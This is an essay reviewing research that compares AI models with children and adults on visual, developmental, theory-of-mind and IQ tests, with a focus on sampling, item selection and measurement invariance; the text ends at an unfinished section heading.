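*KidVis*, a second benchmark from January 2026, tests whether models have the visual abilities of a six-year-old (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It has ten tasks of 50 multiple-choice questions each, based on standard tests of children's visual perception. The tasks include completing a jigsaw, following a spiral maze, finding a shape hidden in a tangle of lines, and counting the legs of an animal that may have an extra one.

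The children averaged 95.32 out of 100. The best of 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 67.33, followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 65.51. None of the openly available models reached 40. GPT-5 did best on visual memory questions, where it scored 82 against the children's 96, and worst on tracking, where it scored 48 against 96. When a picture showed a cat with five legs, models tended to answer that it had four. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that models' knowledge of the world overrides what is in the image.

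The baseline consisted of only three children, aged six or seven, which limits the conclusions it can support. It does show that all three of these children beat GPT-5 by at least 18 points. Their average was 95.32 and no child can score above 100, so the lowest score must have been at least 86 (two scores of 100 and one of 86 give that average).

The three children's results are much weaker evidence about six-year-olds in general. If only half of all children this age could beat GPT-5, three picked at random would all beat it one time in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125). Statisticians conventionally rule out explanations that would produce the result less than one time in twenty. By that standard, three successes out of three are compatible with a true share as low as 37%. The real share is probably a lot higher, because all three did so well, but this is a judgement about how children's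 scores are likely to spread, and three children are too few to confirm it. These three may also differ from other children in ways that affect their scores, such as having parents who buy puzzle books.

Wang and colleagues call the children's score a "physiological baseline" and describe the tasks as instinctive for people. This seems wrong for at least one of the ten tasks, reading a clock. Children learn to read clocks from adults, often at around the age of these three children, and a child who hasn't been taught will fail even with good eyesight. The score measures eyesight, schooling and experience together, as a child's score on almost any test does.

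### Does it follow that AI is worse than a toddler?

Larger samples would fix only part of the problem, because child comparisons also depend on which items the testers include. In an invented example, a child and an AI system each solve 50 of 100 varied puzzles, and which ones the child solves is unrelated to which ones the AI solves. The AI will solve about 25 of the child's 50. A tester who keeps only the puzzles the child solved will report 100% for the child and about 50% for the AI. A tester who keeps only the puzzles the AI solved will report the reverse. Neither tester has made a mistake in running the test, even though the child and the AI did equally well on the full set.

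BabyVision is less extreme than this. Chen and colleagues chose kinds of task that young children can do, but they did not select individual puzzles by whether children had passed them, and the three-year-olds failed many. The choice of tasks still favours children, as does the decision to leave out pictures that involve reading or cultural knowledge, at which models are strong. Leaving those out makes sense if the aim is to isolate vision, but it means we can't conclude from the result who is better at seeing in general. A fair test of that would include reading a street sign, naming a breed of dog and recognising a famous building from an odd angle, and a toddler would do much worse than a model on those tasks.

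The results support the claim that six-year-olds can do some visual tasks that the models of January 2026 mostly could not, and it is reasonable to look for such tasks deliberately to show that they exist. But ranking AI systems below toddlers would require a balanced sample of tasks, which this selection is not.

Researchers can make the choice of items less arbitrary by starting from a test that psychologists have already built for children. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) does this with the NIH Baby Toolbox, a set of standard measures for infants and toddlers from the US National Institutes of Health. Its ten tasks for AI models adapt every measure in the toolbox that involves vision, so its developers had less freedom to pick tasks that machines fail. However, a task that a baby performs by looking or reaching has to become a question that a model can answer, and the scores of real babies may not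 apply to the new version.

Differences in how children and models answer can distort a comparison even when the pictures are identical. EvalScope's *baby vision*, a guide to running the benchmark, includes a puzzle with seven rows of seven tigers. One tiger has no ears, and the correct answer is its position, "(4,7)". A young child could point to it. A model that found the right tiger but miscounted the columns would get no credit and would wrongly appear unable to see the difference.

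Chen and colleagues tested this possibility. They noted that children trace and mark pictures before they can explain their answers, and they turned 280 of the puzzles into drawing tasks for image-generating systems, which had to circle the odd one out or draw the route through the maze. The best of the three systems, Google's Nano Banana Pro, solved 18.3%, and none of them solved a single maze. The results gave no sign that drawing would reveal an ability that answers in words had missed. But the image generators were different systems from the ones that had answered in words, so we still don't know how many puzzles Gemini 3 Pro would have solved if it could have pointed.

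Eunice Yiu and colleagues (2024) designed *KiVA* to help show where a test-taker goes wrong, which a single overall score would not reveal. Test-takers see an everyday object change in colour, size, number or orientation, then answer three questions: what kind of change it was, how exactly the object changed, and what a new object would look like after the same change. The study tested adults, children aged three to five, and models of the time, including GPT-4V and OpenAI's o1. The models could often name the kind of change but had trouble specifying it and applying it to a new object, while even the young children did much better. The models handled colour and size better than number, rotation and reflection. A model that gets the first question right and the second wrong has at least detected what changed, so poor visual perception can't fully explain its error.

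Few of these studies tested enough children to show what is normal at a given age. The main exception is LEVANTE-bench, which tested far more children.

### What the expert exams had missed

Despite these faults, the child tests showed large differences between models that had looked about equally good with pictures on a harder exam. MMMU is a large benchmark of college-level questions with images, from 30 subjects. In February 2026 Alibaba Cloud listed MMMU scores of 87.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, 86.7% for GPT-5.2 and 80.7% for Claude Opus 4.5. On the BabyVision puzzles they scored 49.7%, 34.4% and 14.2%, a gap of 35.5 points between the highest and lowest, compared with 6.5 on MMMU.

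This is partly because models can answer many exam questions about images without seeing the image. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model scored 42.9% on MMMU with the pictures removed. A question about an X-ray may include the patient's age and symptoms, and a model with enough medical knowledge can often guess the diagnosis from those. A question about which line leads to the blue bin has no such clues, so a model that can't follow the line will probably get it wrong. The best argument for using tasks that young children can do is that they require so little knowledge that a system can't use its knowledge to make up for poor vision.

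Some of the strongest models still had this weakness months later. According to the Qwen team's August figures, Claude Fable 5 scored 92.6% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, but 42.5% on BabyVision without code tools. An engineer who wants a model to trace a wire through a circuit diagram would learn more from the BabyVision score, and would have good reason to leave the code interpreter on.

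## Do AI abilities arrive in the order and groupings of childhood?

Saying that an AI system has reached a developmental stage is a stronger claim than saying it matched six-year-olds on a test, because knowing a child's stage should let us predict what else the child can do. That prediction works only if abilities appear together and in a fixed order, and if later abilities depend on earlier ones.

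Piaget's four stages are the best-known version of this idea. In the sensorimotor stage, from birth to about two, infants learn by looking and acting, and they discover that objects still exist when out of sight. In the preoperational stage, until about seven, children use words and symbols, but appearances easily mislead them. In the concrete operational stage, until eleven or twelve, they reason systematically about real objects. In the formal operational stage, they reason about abstractions and hypotheses. In Piaget's theory, a child can move through the stages quickly or slowly but cannot skip one, because each is a prerequisite for the next (Winstanley, 2022, *Stages in Theory and Experiment. Fuzzy-Structuralism and Piagetian Stages*).

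Children do not fit Piaget's theory very well. When a ball of clay is rolled into a sausage, children first understand that the amount of clay stays the same, later that the weight does, and later still that the volume does. In Piaget's theory all three depend on a single mental structure, so a child should master them together. Piaget called this kind of lag within a stage horizontal *décalage*, from the French for a gap. The timing also varies with culture. Winstanley describes research in which Inuit and Aboriginal Australian children acquired spatial concepts sooner than Ebrié children in Ivory Coast, while the Ebrié children, who came from farming communities, mostly understood conservation sooner.

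Even if abilities arrive in a fixed order, we may learn little about the mind from it. Brainerd (1978), in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*, points out that multiplication is defined as repeated addition, so any valid pair of tests will show that children can add before they can multiply. Brainerd also objects that it is circular to say a child fails because she is preoperational if the only evidence for the stage is that she fails such tasks. The same objection applies to explaining a language model's failures by its stage.

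### Two Piagetian tests that disagree

*CogLM* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on 1,220 multiple-choice text questions covering ten of Piaget's abilities. The team also collected 141 usable questionnaires from people aged 6 to 20 and fitted a formula that converts scores into ages. The formula gave GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, an age of 20.0 years and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo an age of 16.1. The models tended to do worse on abilities from later stages, which the team interpreted as matching human development.

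This may only show that the later-stage questions were harder. The planning questions were about four times as long as those on whether objects persist. GPT-4's results within the last stage were also very uneven, which a single age of 20 doesn't show. After a correction for guessing, GPT-4 scored 99.4% on deduction but 59.4% on planning, while adults scored 100% and 95.6%.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, found nearly the opposite order in tests with images and videos. Their benchmark, CoreCognition, has 1,503 questions on twelve abilities, which they assigned to Piaget's stages. Across 230 models from 2024 and early 2025, performance was better on the later-stage abilities than on the early ones, while adults did well on both.

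| Ability | Stage assigned | Adults | GPT-4o | InternVL3-78B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | Sensorimotor | 88.1% | 52.9% | 64.4% |
| Seeing another's viewpoint | Concrete operational | 92.0% | 43.1% | 70.8% |
| Conservation | Concrete operational | 88.9% | 70.0% | 73.6% |
| Understanding intentions | Formal operational | 82.0% | 85.2% | 34.0% |
| Using tools | Formal operational | 91.9% | 96.9% | 91.2% |

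Li and colleagues connect their result with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 observation that machines do poorly at some things people find effortless, such as perception and movement, and do well at others that people find hard. The usual explanation is that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to perfect sight and movement but far less time for algebra. A model has no such history, so what it learns easily depends more on its training data, which can include the large amount of algebra on the internet.

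The paradox fits the results, but the reversed order depends partly on how Li and colleagues assigned the stages. They put tool use and understanding intentions in the last stage, although toddlers use spoons and infants seem to understand something about what other people are reaching for. Of the two models in the table, GPT-4o is much better at intentions than at viewpoints, while the reverse is true of InternVL3. If models do not share an order, there is no single "AI order" to compare with the children's.

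The format of the questions also matters. CogLM uses written questions, such as whether a ball is still on the table after a cloth covers it, and GPT-4 scored 96.0% on questions of this kind. CoreCognition includes videos in which a ball is under one of several cups and someone shuffles the cups. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, scored 48.9% on that benchmark's object permanence questions. Following a shuffled cup takes more than knowing that hidden things still exist, and a one-year-old might fail it too. So we can't conclude from either score whether a model has object permanence in Piaget's sense.

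### Three levels of comparison in LEVANTE-bench

LEVANTE-bench, from June 2026, compares models directly with 1,547 children instead of assigning the models stages. Tan and colleagues tested 19 open models and three commercial ones (GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) on vocabulary, sentence understanding, mathematics, reasoning about other people's beliefs and feelings, completing visual patterns, and mental rotation. In mental rotation, the test-taker decides which of two shapes is a rotated copy of a third and which is its mirror image. Each child saw only items matched to their ability, so Tan and colleagues used item response theory to estimate how the children would have done on the rest.

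The first level of comparison tested whether the same tasks are hard for children and models. The larger models agreed with children more, but all agreed less than two random halves of the children did with each other. Models were too good at vocabulary and too bad at mental rotation to match the children's pattern. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every mathematics item in the item-level comparison right, yet on mental rotation all 22 models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The agreement measures are rough because each correlation rests on only six tasks.

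The second level is items within a task, where models that develop as children do should mostly do well on the items that children find easy. The correlations between item difficulty for children and for models were mostly positive but small. Relative to their own averages in mathematics, children were better than models at addition and much worse at multiplication and fractions. Models did worst at counting objects in a picture. In mental rotation, children did better with flat shapes and models did better with solid ones, although the models' result may not mean much because they were hardly better than chance.

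The third level is about wrong answers. Suppose that 60% of children choose the correct answer A, 30% choose B, and 5% each choose C and D. Over repeated runs, a model chooses A 60% of the time, B 5%, C 30% and D 5%. The model is exactly as accurate as the children but makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the share of children choosing an option, q is the model's share, and the sum runs over the options. Identical patterns give 0, and this example gives about 0.45. The researchers ran each model at least ten times per item and compared it separately with children at different levels of ability.

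In mathematics, sentence understanding and reasoning about others, the smallest models' errors best matched those of lower-ability children, who were often younger, while larger models' errors best matched those of higher-ability children. This is the study's best evidence for a resemblance to child development. The pattern did not hold for vocabulary or visual patterns, where the match depended more on the particular model.

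A bigger model is a separate model, not an older version of a small one, so comparing models of different sizes does not show how a single model develops. Tan and colleagues could not follow one model as it learned because they had no copies saved at successive points in training. A weak model and a struggling child may also look alike only because both are guessing. A small model's score can also depend heavily on the prompt. The smallest Qwen model scored between 27.9% and 57.0% in mathematics with different prompts, so any age based on that score would depend on the prompt too.

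### Asking an agent to be seven

Shen, Zhang and colleagues tested whether an AI agent can behave like a child of a given age on request (*Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, May 2026). Their benchmark, ChildAgentEval, has ten tasks modelled on the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children. The agent does them in a web browser, where it has to click, type and remember things from one page to the next. Shen and colleagues told agents built on six models to act as a child of 7, 10, 13 or 16.

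An agent that did this well would score higher as the requested age rose, but most did not. GPT-5.4's uneven results are typical.

| Requested age | Share of total score | Overall z | Verbal z | Working memory z | Visual reasoning z | Processing speed z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.53 | +2.07 | +5.33 | +5.33 | −2.00 | −1.40 |
| 10 | 0.49 | +1.33 | +4.93 | +5.33 | −2.93 | −2.33 |
| 13 | 0.46 | +0.13 | +2.93 | +4.73 | −3.20 | −3.20 |
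| 16 | 0.52 | +0.20 | +2.47 | +4.47 | −3.20 | −2.13 |

The agent's total score is almost the same at ages 7 and 16, but its overall z-score drops from far above average to about average because the norms for sixteen-year-olds are higher. Within each row, the domain scores differ by several standard deviations, so no single age would describe the profile.

These z-scores are rough. The Wechsler items are confidential, so Shen and colleagues wrote new ones, but they converted the results with existing norm tables. Children's scores on one set of items may poorly predict their scores on another, especially one presented in a browser.

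If an agent playing a seven-year-old fails a task, the benchmark score also cannot show whether it is playing the part well or is unable to do the task. Comparing results across the requested ages helps a little. GPT-5.4 repeated strings of digits perfectly at all four ages, so it failed to act like a child on that task. It solved at most 15% of the block-design puzzles at any age, even sixteen, so the more likely explanation there is inability or trouble with the web page.

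Shen and colleagues then added explicit limits on vocabulary, memory and reasoning, drawn from recordings and writing by children and adolescents. GPT-5.4's total now rose from 0.41 for the youngest group to 0.50 for the oldest, and the other three proprietary models also improved with requested age. The two open models showed no clear trend. The limits were stricter for younger ages, which accounts for some of the rise. Despite the memory limits, GPT-5.4 still had a perfect digit span at every age.

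Shen and colleagues motivate this work by arguing that a tutor for children should fit its language and reasoning to what the child can follow, and that benchmarks rewarding only correct answers won't show whether it does. This seems right, but a good teacher of seven-year-olds doesn't have to think like a seven-year-old. The most direct test of a tutor is whether children understand its explanations. Simulated children would be more useful for testing a tutor before real children use it, and then it would matter a lot whether they forget and misunderstand as real children do.

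### From preschooler to PhD

The most influential developmental comparisons have come from people who never tested children. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* that AI had progressed from "preschooler" with GPT-2 to "smart high-schooler" with GPT-4 in four years. He placed GPT-3, released in 2020, at elementary-school level. The same month Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, described GPT-3 as having "toddler-level intelligence" and GPT-4 as having that of a smart high-schooler. She expected "PhD intelligence for specific tasks" within a couple of years. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, chief executive Sam Altman compared GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything".

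GPT-3 was described as a toddler, an elementary-school pupil or a high-school student, depending on the speaker. These labels are more than ten years apart, and real measurements of one model would not usually differ that much. The labels make more sense as impressions of how useful each model felt, and the speakers agree on the main point, that each model was a large improvement on the last. Aschenbrenner himself called the analogy highly imperfect, and Murati's comparison carried an important restriction, "for specific tasks."

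An uneven profile is a bigger problem for the ladder than the disagreement about where each model stands. If a new colleague is a smart high-school student, we infer that they can count the chairs in a room and keep track of a ball under a cup, because nearly all high-school students can. The same inference often failed for the models of 2024. A PhD is even less like a developmental stage. Nearly everyone passes through preschool and high-school age, but few people earn a doctorate, and those who do are experts in one narrow field. The top of the ladder therefore compares AI with a small, selected group of adults, as the science benchmark GPQA does, while the bottom compares it with ordinary children.

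The ladder also encourages people to treat its steps as equal. Aschenbrenner forecast that by 2027 AI would make another jump as large as the one from preschooler to high-schooler. But no one can measure a second jump of that size from high school, because the steps, like years of mental age, have no fixed size. His case for rapid progress does not need the school analogy, since it rested mainly on trends in computing power and algorithms. A forecaster could avoid this measurement problem by naming the tasks a future system will be able to do.

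### Comparing how children and models learn

Developmental comparisons are better supported when researchers study how a model learns, because they can save copies of it throughout training and test each one. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) showed that different models learn grammatical phenomena in a consistent order. In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) asked whether children follow the same order. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, 48 times from different random starting points, testing it every 100 steps. For comparison, they used existing speech data from 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to just under six years.

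Three tests allowed a comparison with children. Children first produce simple sentences, then questions, then sentences with relative clauses such as "the boy that I saw sang". Forty-six of the 48 models learned to match subjects and verbs in these three kinds of sentence in the same order as children. There are six possible orders, so about eight models would match by chance if each model's order were random. However, the models had the same design and were trained on the same text, so they would tend to agree with each other regardless of the order in children. As evidence that models follow children's order, the result is therefore closer to one match with a one-in-six chance than to 46 independent matches.

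The models' learning was also less stage-like than the order suggests. Nearly all the abilities began improving at the start of training and differed mainly in how fast they improved. If a researcher counts an ability as learned once it passes some threshold, abilities that grow at the same time will seem to arrive one after another. Children's abilities might also grow this way, but researchers can't test toddlers as often as they can test models.

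Some of the models' apparent grammar was a shortcut: matching the verb to the nearest noun. This works for "the cat of the lady is hungry" but fails for "the cats of the lady are hungry", where the nearest noun is singular and the subject is plural. On the hardest of the three kinds of sentence, the models did no better than chance when the shortcut failed. Two learners can therefore pass the same tests in the same order by different means.

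Children and language models differ more clearly in how they learn words. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (Chang and Bergen, 2021) followed over 600 words that young children commonly learn and found that the models relied far more on word frequency than children do. The concreteness of a word's meaning also had a very different effect on the models than on children, which makes sense if children learn "ball" partly by playing with one.

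The models may have looked unlike children only because they had read so much more. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) estimate that children's early experience amounts to 10 to 100 million words, while many large models train on one to ten trillion. BabyLM, a research competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to training models on 10 or 100 million words. According to *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), the larger limit represents what an English-speaking child hears by about age twelve.

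BabyLM matches the amount of language children hear better than the kind. Its text includes film and television subtitles and simplified Wikipedia articles. In the best entries from the first three rounds, speech addressed to children made up 11%, 10% and 0% of the training text, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). More of it may not help much. *BabyBabelLM* (2025), which extends the approach beyond English, cites a study of English, French and German in which training on such speech did not consistently improve models' grammar.

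Michael Frank, the psychologist who co-wrote the study with Feng, compared the speed of word learning directly. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, used repeated reports from the parents of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months in three languages, and trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly a three-year-old's total. Leaving out constants, the model of children's ability is:

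ability = efficiency + κ × ln(age)

Ability here is on the same scale as in Rasch's formula, so it determines the odds that a child says a given word. If κ is 1, a child learns the same amount from each hour of language at any age, and a 10% increase in age, such as from 20 to 22 months, raises the odds by 10%. Frank's estimates of κ for children ran from 10.6 to 13.3. At the low end, the same increase in age multiplies the odds by 1.1 to the power 10.6, or about 2.7, so children learn far more from each hour as they get older. The equivalent figure for the language models was close to 1.

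This is the most informative of the comparisons with children because it concerns how learning changes and does not depend on giving either learner an age. It also suggests looking for the cause in children's improving memory and processing speed, and in their use of words they know to work out new ones. Frank's evidence is limited because parents report what a child says, which may lag behind what the child understands, and because a statistical fit cannot identify which of these changes matters. Large models can pick up a new word from a few examples in a prompt, but they usually gain that ability only after far more training than a child gets.

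### Giving models a baby's view

Children also see things while they listen. In *BabyVLM*, Wang, Chandra and colleagues (2025) trained small vision-language models on video from cameras worn by infants, paired with what adults said to the infants. The models could often match a phrase to a real frame from such a video, but what they had learned did not carry over well to unfamiliar material. They did worse than chance when given an artificial image or an altered phrase.

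The second version, *BabyVLM-V2*, drew on 478 hours of recordings of three infants between about 6 and 32 months. Its model beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o on some tasks involving number. This is impressive for the amount of data, but the model had also trained on 113,000 practice examples, most of them in the format of the test. Toddlers don't get such practice. The original tests for toddlers use cartoon pictures, which the researchers replaced with photographic scenes because cartoons were too unlike the model's training videos. They have tested adults on the new tasks but not yet children, so the results don't show whether the model sees as well as a two-year-old.

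The best reason to continue with such models is that they allow experiments that can't be done on children. Li and colleagues found that object permanence and two other early abilities were only weakly related to later-stage ones across their 230 models, which suggests that the later abilities did not depend on them. But most of the twelve abilities predicted scores on other public benchmarks. Neither correlation shows whether one ability supports another, since a better model tends to be better at many things. A researcher could train two identical models, give only one of them extra practice at tracking hidden objects, and see whether it then learns mechanical reasoning faster. If it does, the early ability is a prerequisite for that kind of model, and a developer whose warehouse robot loses track of boxes hidden behind others would know what to train first.

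## Does a test made for people measure the same thing in an AI?

A child who passes most of the tests for eight-year-olds can probably do many other things that eight-year-olds do. Psychologists know this because they have studied how children's test scores relate to their other abilities. If we apply the same norms to an AI system, we assume measurement invariance, which means that the test measures the same thing in the system as it does in children. Psychologists check this when they use a test with a new group of people, for example after translating it.

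A test is invariant across two groups if test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to:

P(answer | ability, group) = P(answer | ability)

The vertical bar means "given". An item that breaks this rule shows differential item functioning. A well-known example is an intelligence test question that requires knowing what a regatta is. A child from a poor family is more likely to miss it than an equally able child whose parents sail. The children compared must be equally able, because a difference in success rates alone doesn't prove that an item is faulty. Six-year-olds miss most items more often than ten-year-olds because they are less able.

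The LEVANTE-bench results, in which models did well at multiplication and badly at counting objects, look like differential item functioning between models and children.

### How equal totals can hide different abilities

In an invented example, a test has two kinds of story. In story A, someone reads a wrong label on a closed bag, and the test-taker has to say what that person thinks is inside. In story B, the bag is transparent.

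| Test-taker (invented) | Story A | Story B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical person | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| AI system | 95% | 45% | 70% |

People find the two kinds of story equally hard, so the mix doesn't affect a person's expected score. Suppose that people average 7 out of 10 on any mix, with a standard deviation of 1.5. On a test with eight A stories and two B stories, the AI system averages 8 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.45 = 8.5, which is one standard deviation above the human mean, or about the 84th percentile. With two A stories and eight B stories, it averages 5.5, about the 16th percentile. The norms are correct for people in both cases, but the system's percentile depends on the mix.

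This is just as much of a problem when the norm group is experts. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) criticise using the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass, to test language models. They mention three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had made up. A law graduate who passes the exam is very unlikely to invent cases, so the exam has little need to test for it. A model's percentile among law graduates is therefore little evidence of whether it will invent cases.

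When psychologists give a test to two groups of people, they can usually find the faulty items by comparing people from each group who had similar scores on the rest of the test. This method works if most items behave the same way in both groups. In the invented example, no calculation could settle whether story A is unusually easy for the system or story B is unusually hard. Adding more items would not necessarily help, because we don't know in advance which ones behave the same way for people and machines.

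Psychologists can also check whether an item is related to the trait it is meant to measure. Sühr and colleagues did this with a questionnaire for the "Big Five" personality traits. In a sample of 470 people, open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variation in answers to an item about being inventive. In 100 runs of GPT-4, it explained about 6%. One model run 100 times is a poor substitute for 100 people, and they had to drop 18 of the items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied. Still, the questionnaire's scoring clearly did not fit the model.

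An average score can hide this failure. Personality questionnaires include reversed items, such as "is quiet" on a scale for extraversion. If half the items are reversed, a model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything scores 4 on the regular items and 2 on the reversed ones. Its average is 3, close to a typical person's, although its answers have nothing to do with personality.

### Theory of mind in 2023

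The longest argument about invariance in AI concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. Psychologists often test it with false-belief stories. In one, a character leaves a cat in a basket, someone moves it to a box while the character is away, and the child has to say where the character will look. Three-year-olds tend to say the box, where the cat really is. Most children answer correctly a year or two later.

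In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) gave 40 new tasks of this kind to 11 language models. In half of the tasks, a container had a misleading label, and in the other half, an object was moved while the main character was away. In early tests, a version of GPT-3 from November 2022 solved 90% of the tasks. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language.

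The psychologist Tomer Ullman replied by changing the stories slightly. In one, the bag of popcorn is still labelled "chocolate" but is now transparent. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 often failed to recognise that the character would know what was inside. Shapira, Levy and colleagues tested models on six theory-of-mind tasks in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) and also found that their success was far from robust. The title refers to Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' faces.

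Kosinski then made the test much stricter. Each task now included three control stories in which the character's belief is true, for example because she has opened the bag. Each of the four stories also had a reversed version, with the popcorn and chocolate swapped. Every story had one question about the facts and one about the character's belief, so a model had to get 16 answers right to solve one task. GPT-3's score fell from 90% to 60% on the revised tasks, and to 20% with the controls. GPT-4's fell only from 95% to 75%.

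A test designed to find children's mistakes can easily miss an AI's. GPT-3 often answered as if the character must be wrong. Three-year-olds tend to make the opposite mistake, so the original stories would reveal a typical three-year-old's error but not GPT-3's.

The revised 75% led to the widely repeated claim that GPT-4 had matched six-year-olds. The children's figure came from an analysis of 178 earlier studies, which typically used less strict scoring. Solving a task here required 16 correct answers. If a model's errors were independent, it would need to get about 98% of individual answers right to solve roughly 75% of the tasks (0.98^16 ≈ 0.72). A child who got 90% of individual answers right would solve only 19%. GPT-4 may therefore have been better than a six-year-old at these particular stories, so the age label could be too low as well as too high.

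Kosinski also objected that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a model might fail the transparent version because it doesn't understand transparency. The second objection is reasonable, and it is a claim about differential item functioning. If the transparent story tests knowledge of materials in models but hardly tests it in people, a model's failure is weak evidence about its theory of mind. But the same reasoning makes a model's success on the original story harder to interpret.

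A bias can also produce a score above the human level. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, compared GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at recognising false beliefs and indirect requests, but it struggled with faux pas, in which a speaker says something hurtful without realising it. LLaMA2 did better than people on the faux pas test. The researchers then varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, and concluded that LLaMA2's lead was illusory, possibly because it tended to assume the speaker didn't know. GPT's low score was misleading too, because it came from excessive caution about committing to an answer.

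### What later models do on these tests

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, all of which can reason at length before answering. The models were nearly perfect on classic false-belief stories and on a harder set involving lies, sarcasm and double bluffs. The researchers also wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, in case the models had seen the originals in training. The models passed most of these, and Claude did better with its reasoning switched on than off.

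The models still did poorly on two of the changes. When the container was transparent, only GPT-5 got any credit, and it got half. When the object was on top of something instead of inside it, no model got any credit. In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. The expected answer is that Adu will see the flower as soon as he returns. Claude answered that he would look on the chest, and in its reasoning it described the story as a classic false-belief task.

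de Haan and colleagues suggest that a person pictures the scene, while a model has to work out from the words that the flower is in plain view. This is plausible, but they report no human scores on the new stories. Some people might also say that Adu would go to the chest first. Without their answers, we can't tell how much of the models' failure is due to the wording.

The paper also reproduces other researchers' results for somewhat older models on ParaphrasedToMi, a set of reworded belief stories. These results closely resemble the invented example.

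| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B preview | 27.5% | 90.0% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o1-mini | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

The two models' averages are within about five points of each other, but o3-mini nearly always answered as if the character were mistaken, and QwQ usually answered as if the character knew the truth. If we gave these models an "age" from the false-belief questions alone, o3-mini would seem far more advanced than QwQ, but using the true-belief questions instead would reverse the order.

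Stories also leave out much of what people use theory of mind for. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, had models create beliefs in simulated characters by moving people and objects between rooms. To make someone wrongly believe that a clock is in the cupboard, for example, a model could send that person out of the room before moving the clock. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the 40 human participants, who dragged pictures on a screen while the models gave commands. Its results depended more than people's did on the setting, such as a hospital or a wedding. The setting should not matter for understanding beliefs, so even these tasks did not work in quite the same way for GPT-5 as for people.

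In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied the strategies behind people's and GPT-5's scores in two games. In one, an employee chooses in each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. As the employee, GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 people who played that role. In the other, a version of rock-paper-scissors, it beat 184 people. The researchers fitted several mathematical models to the players' moves. In one model, players only repeat what has worked; in another, they also consider how their own moves will influence the opponent. The second model fitted the human employees best. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit its opponent.

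The employee game also shows why researchers should examine how a model gets its score. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash earned far more when prompted to predict the employer's choice first, yet its predictions were right less than half the time. Across the groups, players who switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped partly by making Gemini harder to predict. From its earnings alone, we would probably conclude that it had become better at predicting its opponent.

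### Giving a model an IQ

Intelligence scales are meant to measure something broader than theory-of-mind tests do, because they combine many tasks into one number. Isaac Galatzer-Levy and colleagues gave language models much of Wechsler's adult scale in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024) and converted the results to percentiles using the adult norms. Most models scored at or above the 99.5th percentile on working memory and at or above the 98th on verbal comprehension. On perceptual reasoning, which uses pictures, the models that accept images scored between the 0.1th and 10th percentiles.

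Suppose that a model is at the 99.5th percentile on working memory and the 1st on perceptual reasoning. Its z-scores are about +2.6 and −2.3, and their average would give an IQ of about 102, like that of an ordinary adult. But hardly any adults have such a profile. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.5 in people, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 1 (√(2 − 2 × 0.5)), and only about one person in a million would have a gap of 4.9 or more.

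Combining the scores makes sense for people because those who do well on one part of the scale tend to do well on the others, so the total helps predict how someone will do on a new task. For the model above, the total would be a poor guide to performance on almost any task. The separate scores are more useful, since they at least show that the model can repeat long strings of digits and can't solve picture puzzles. They still need careful interpretation, because a person who can repeat a long string of digits has an unusually good short-term memory, whereas a model has the digits in its input and can copy them.

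The rules for giving the test can also distort a model's score. Shen and colleagues modelled their tasks on Wechsler's scale for children and kept its rule of ending a subtest after a set number of failures in a row. This saves time with children, because the items get harder and a child who has failed several will probably fail the rest. But if a model finds the later items easier than the earlier ones, the rule can stop the test before the model reaches them, making its score too low.

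### When people disagree with the answer key

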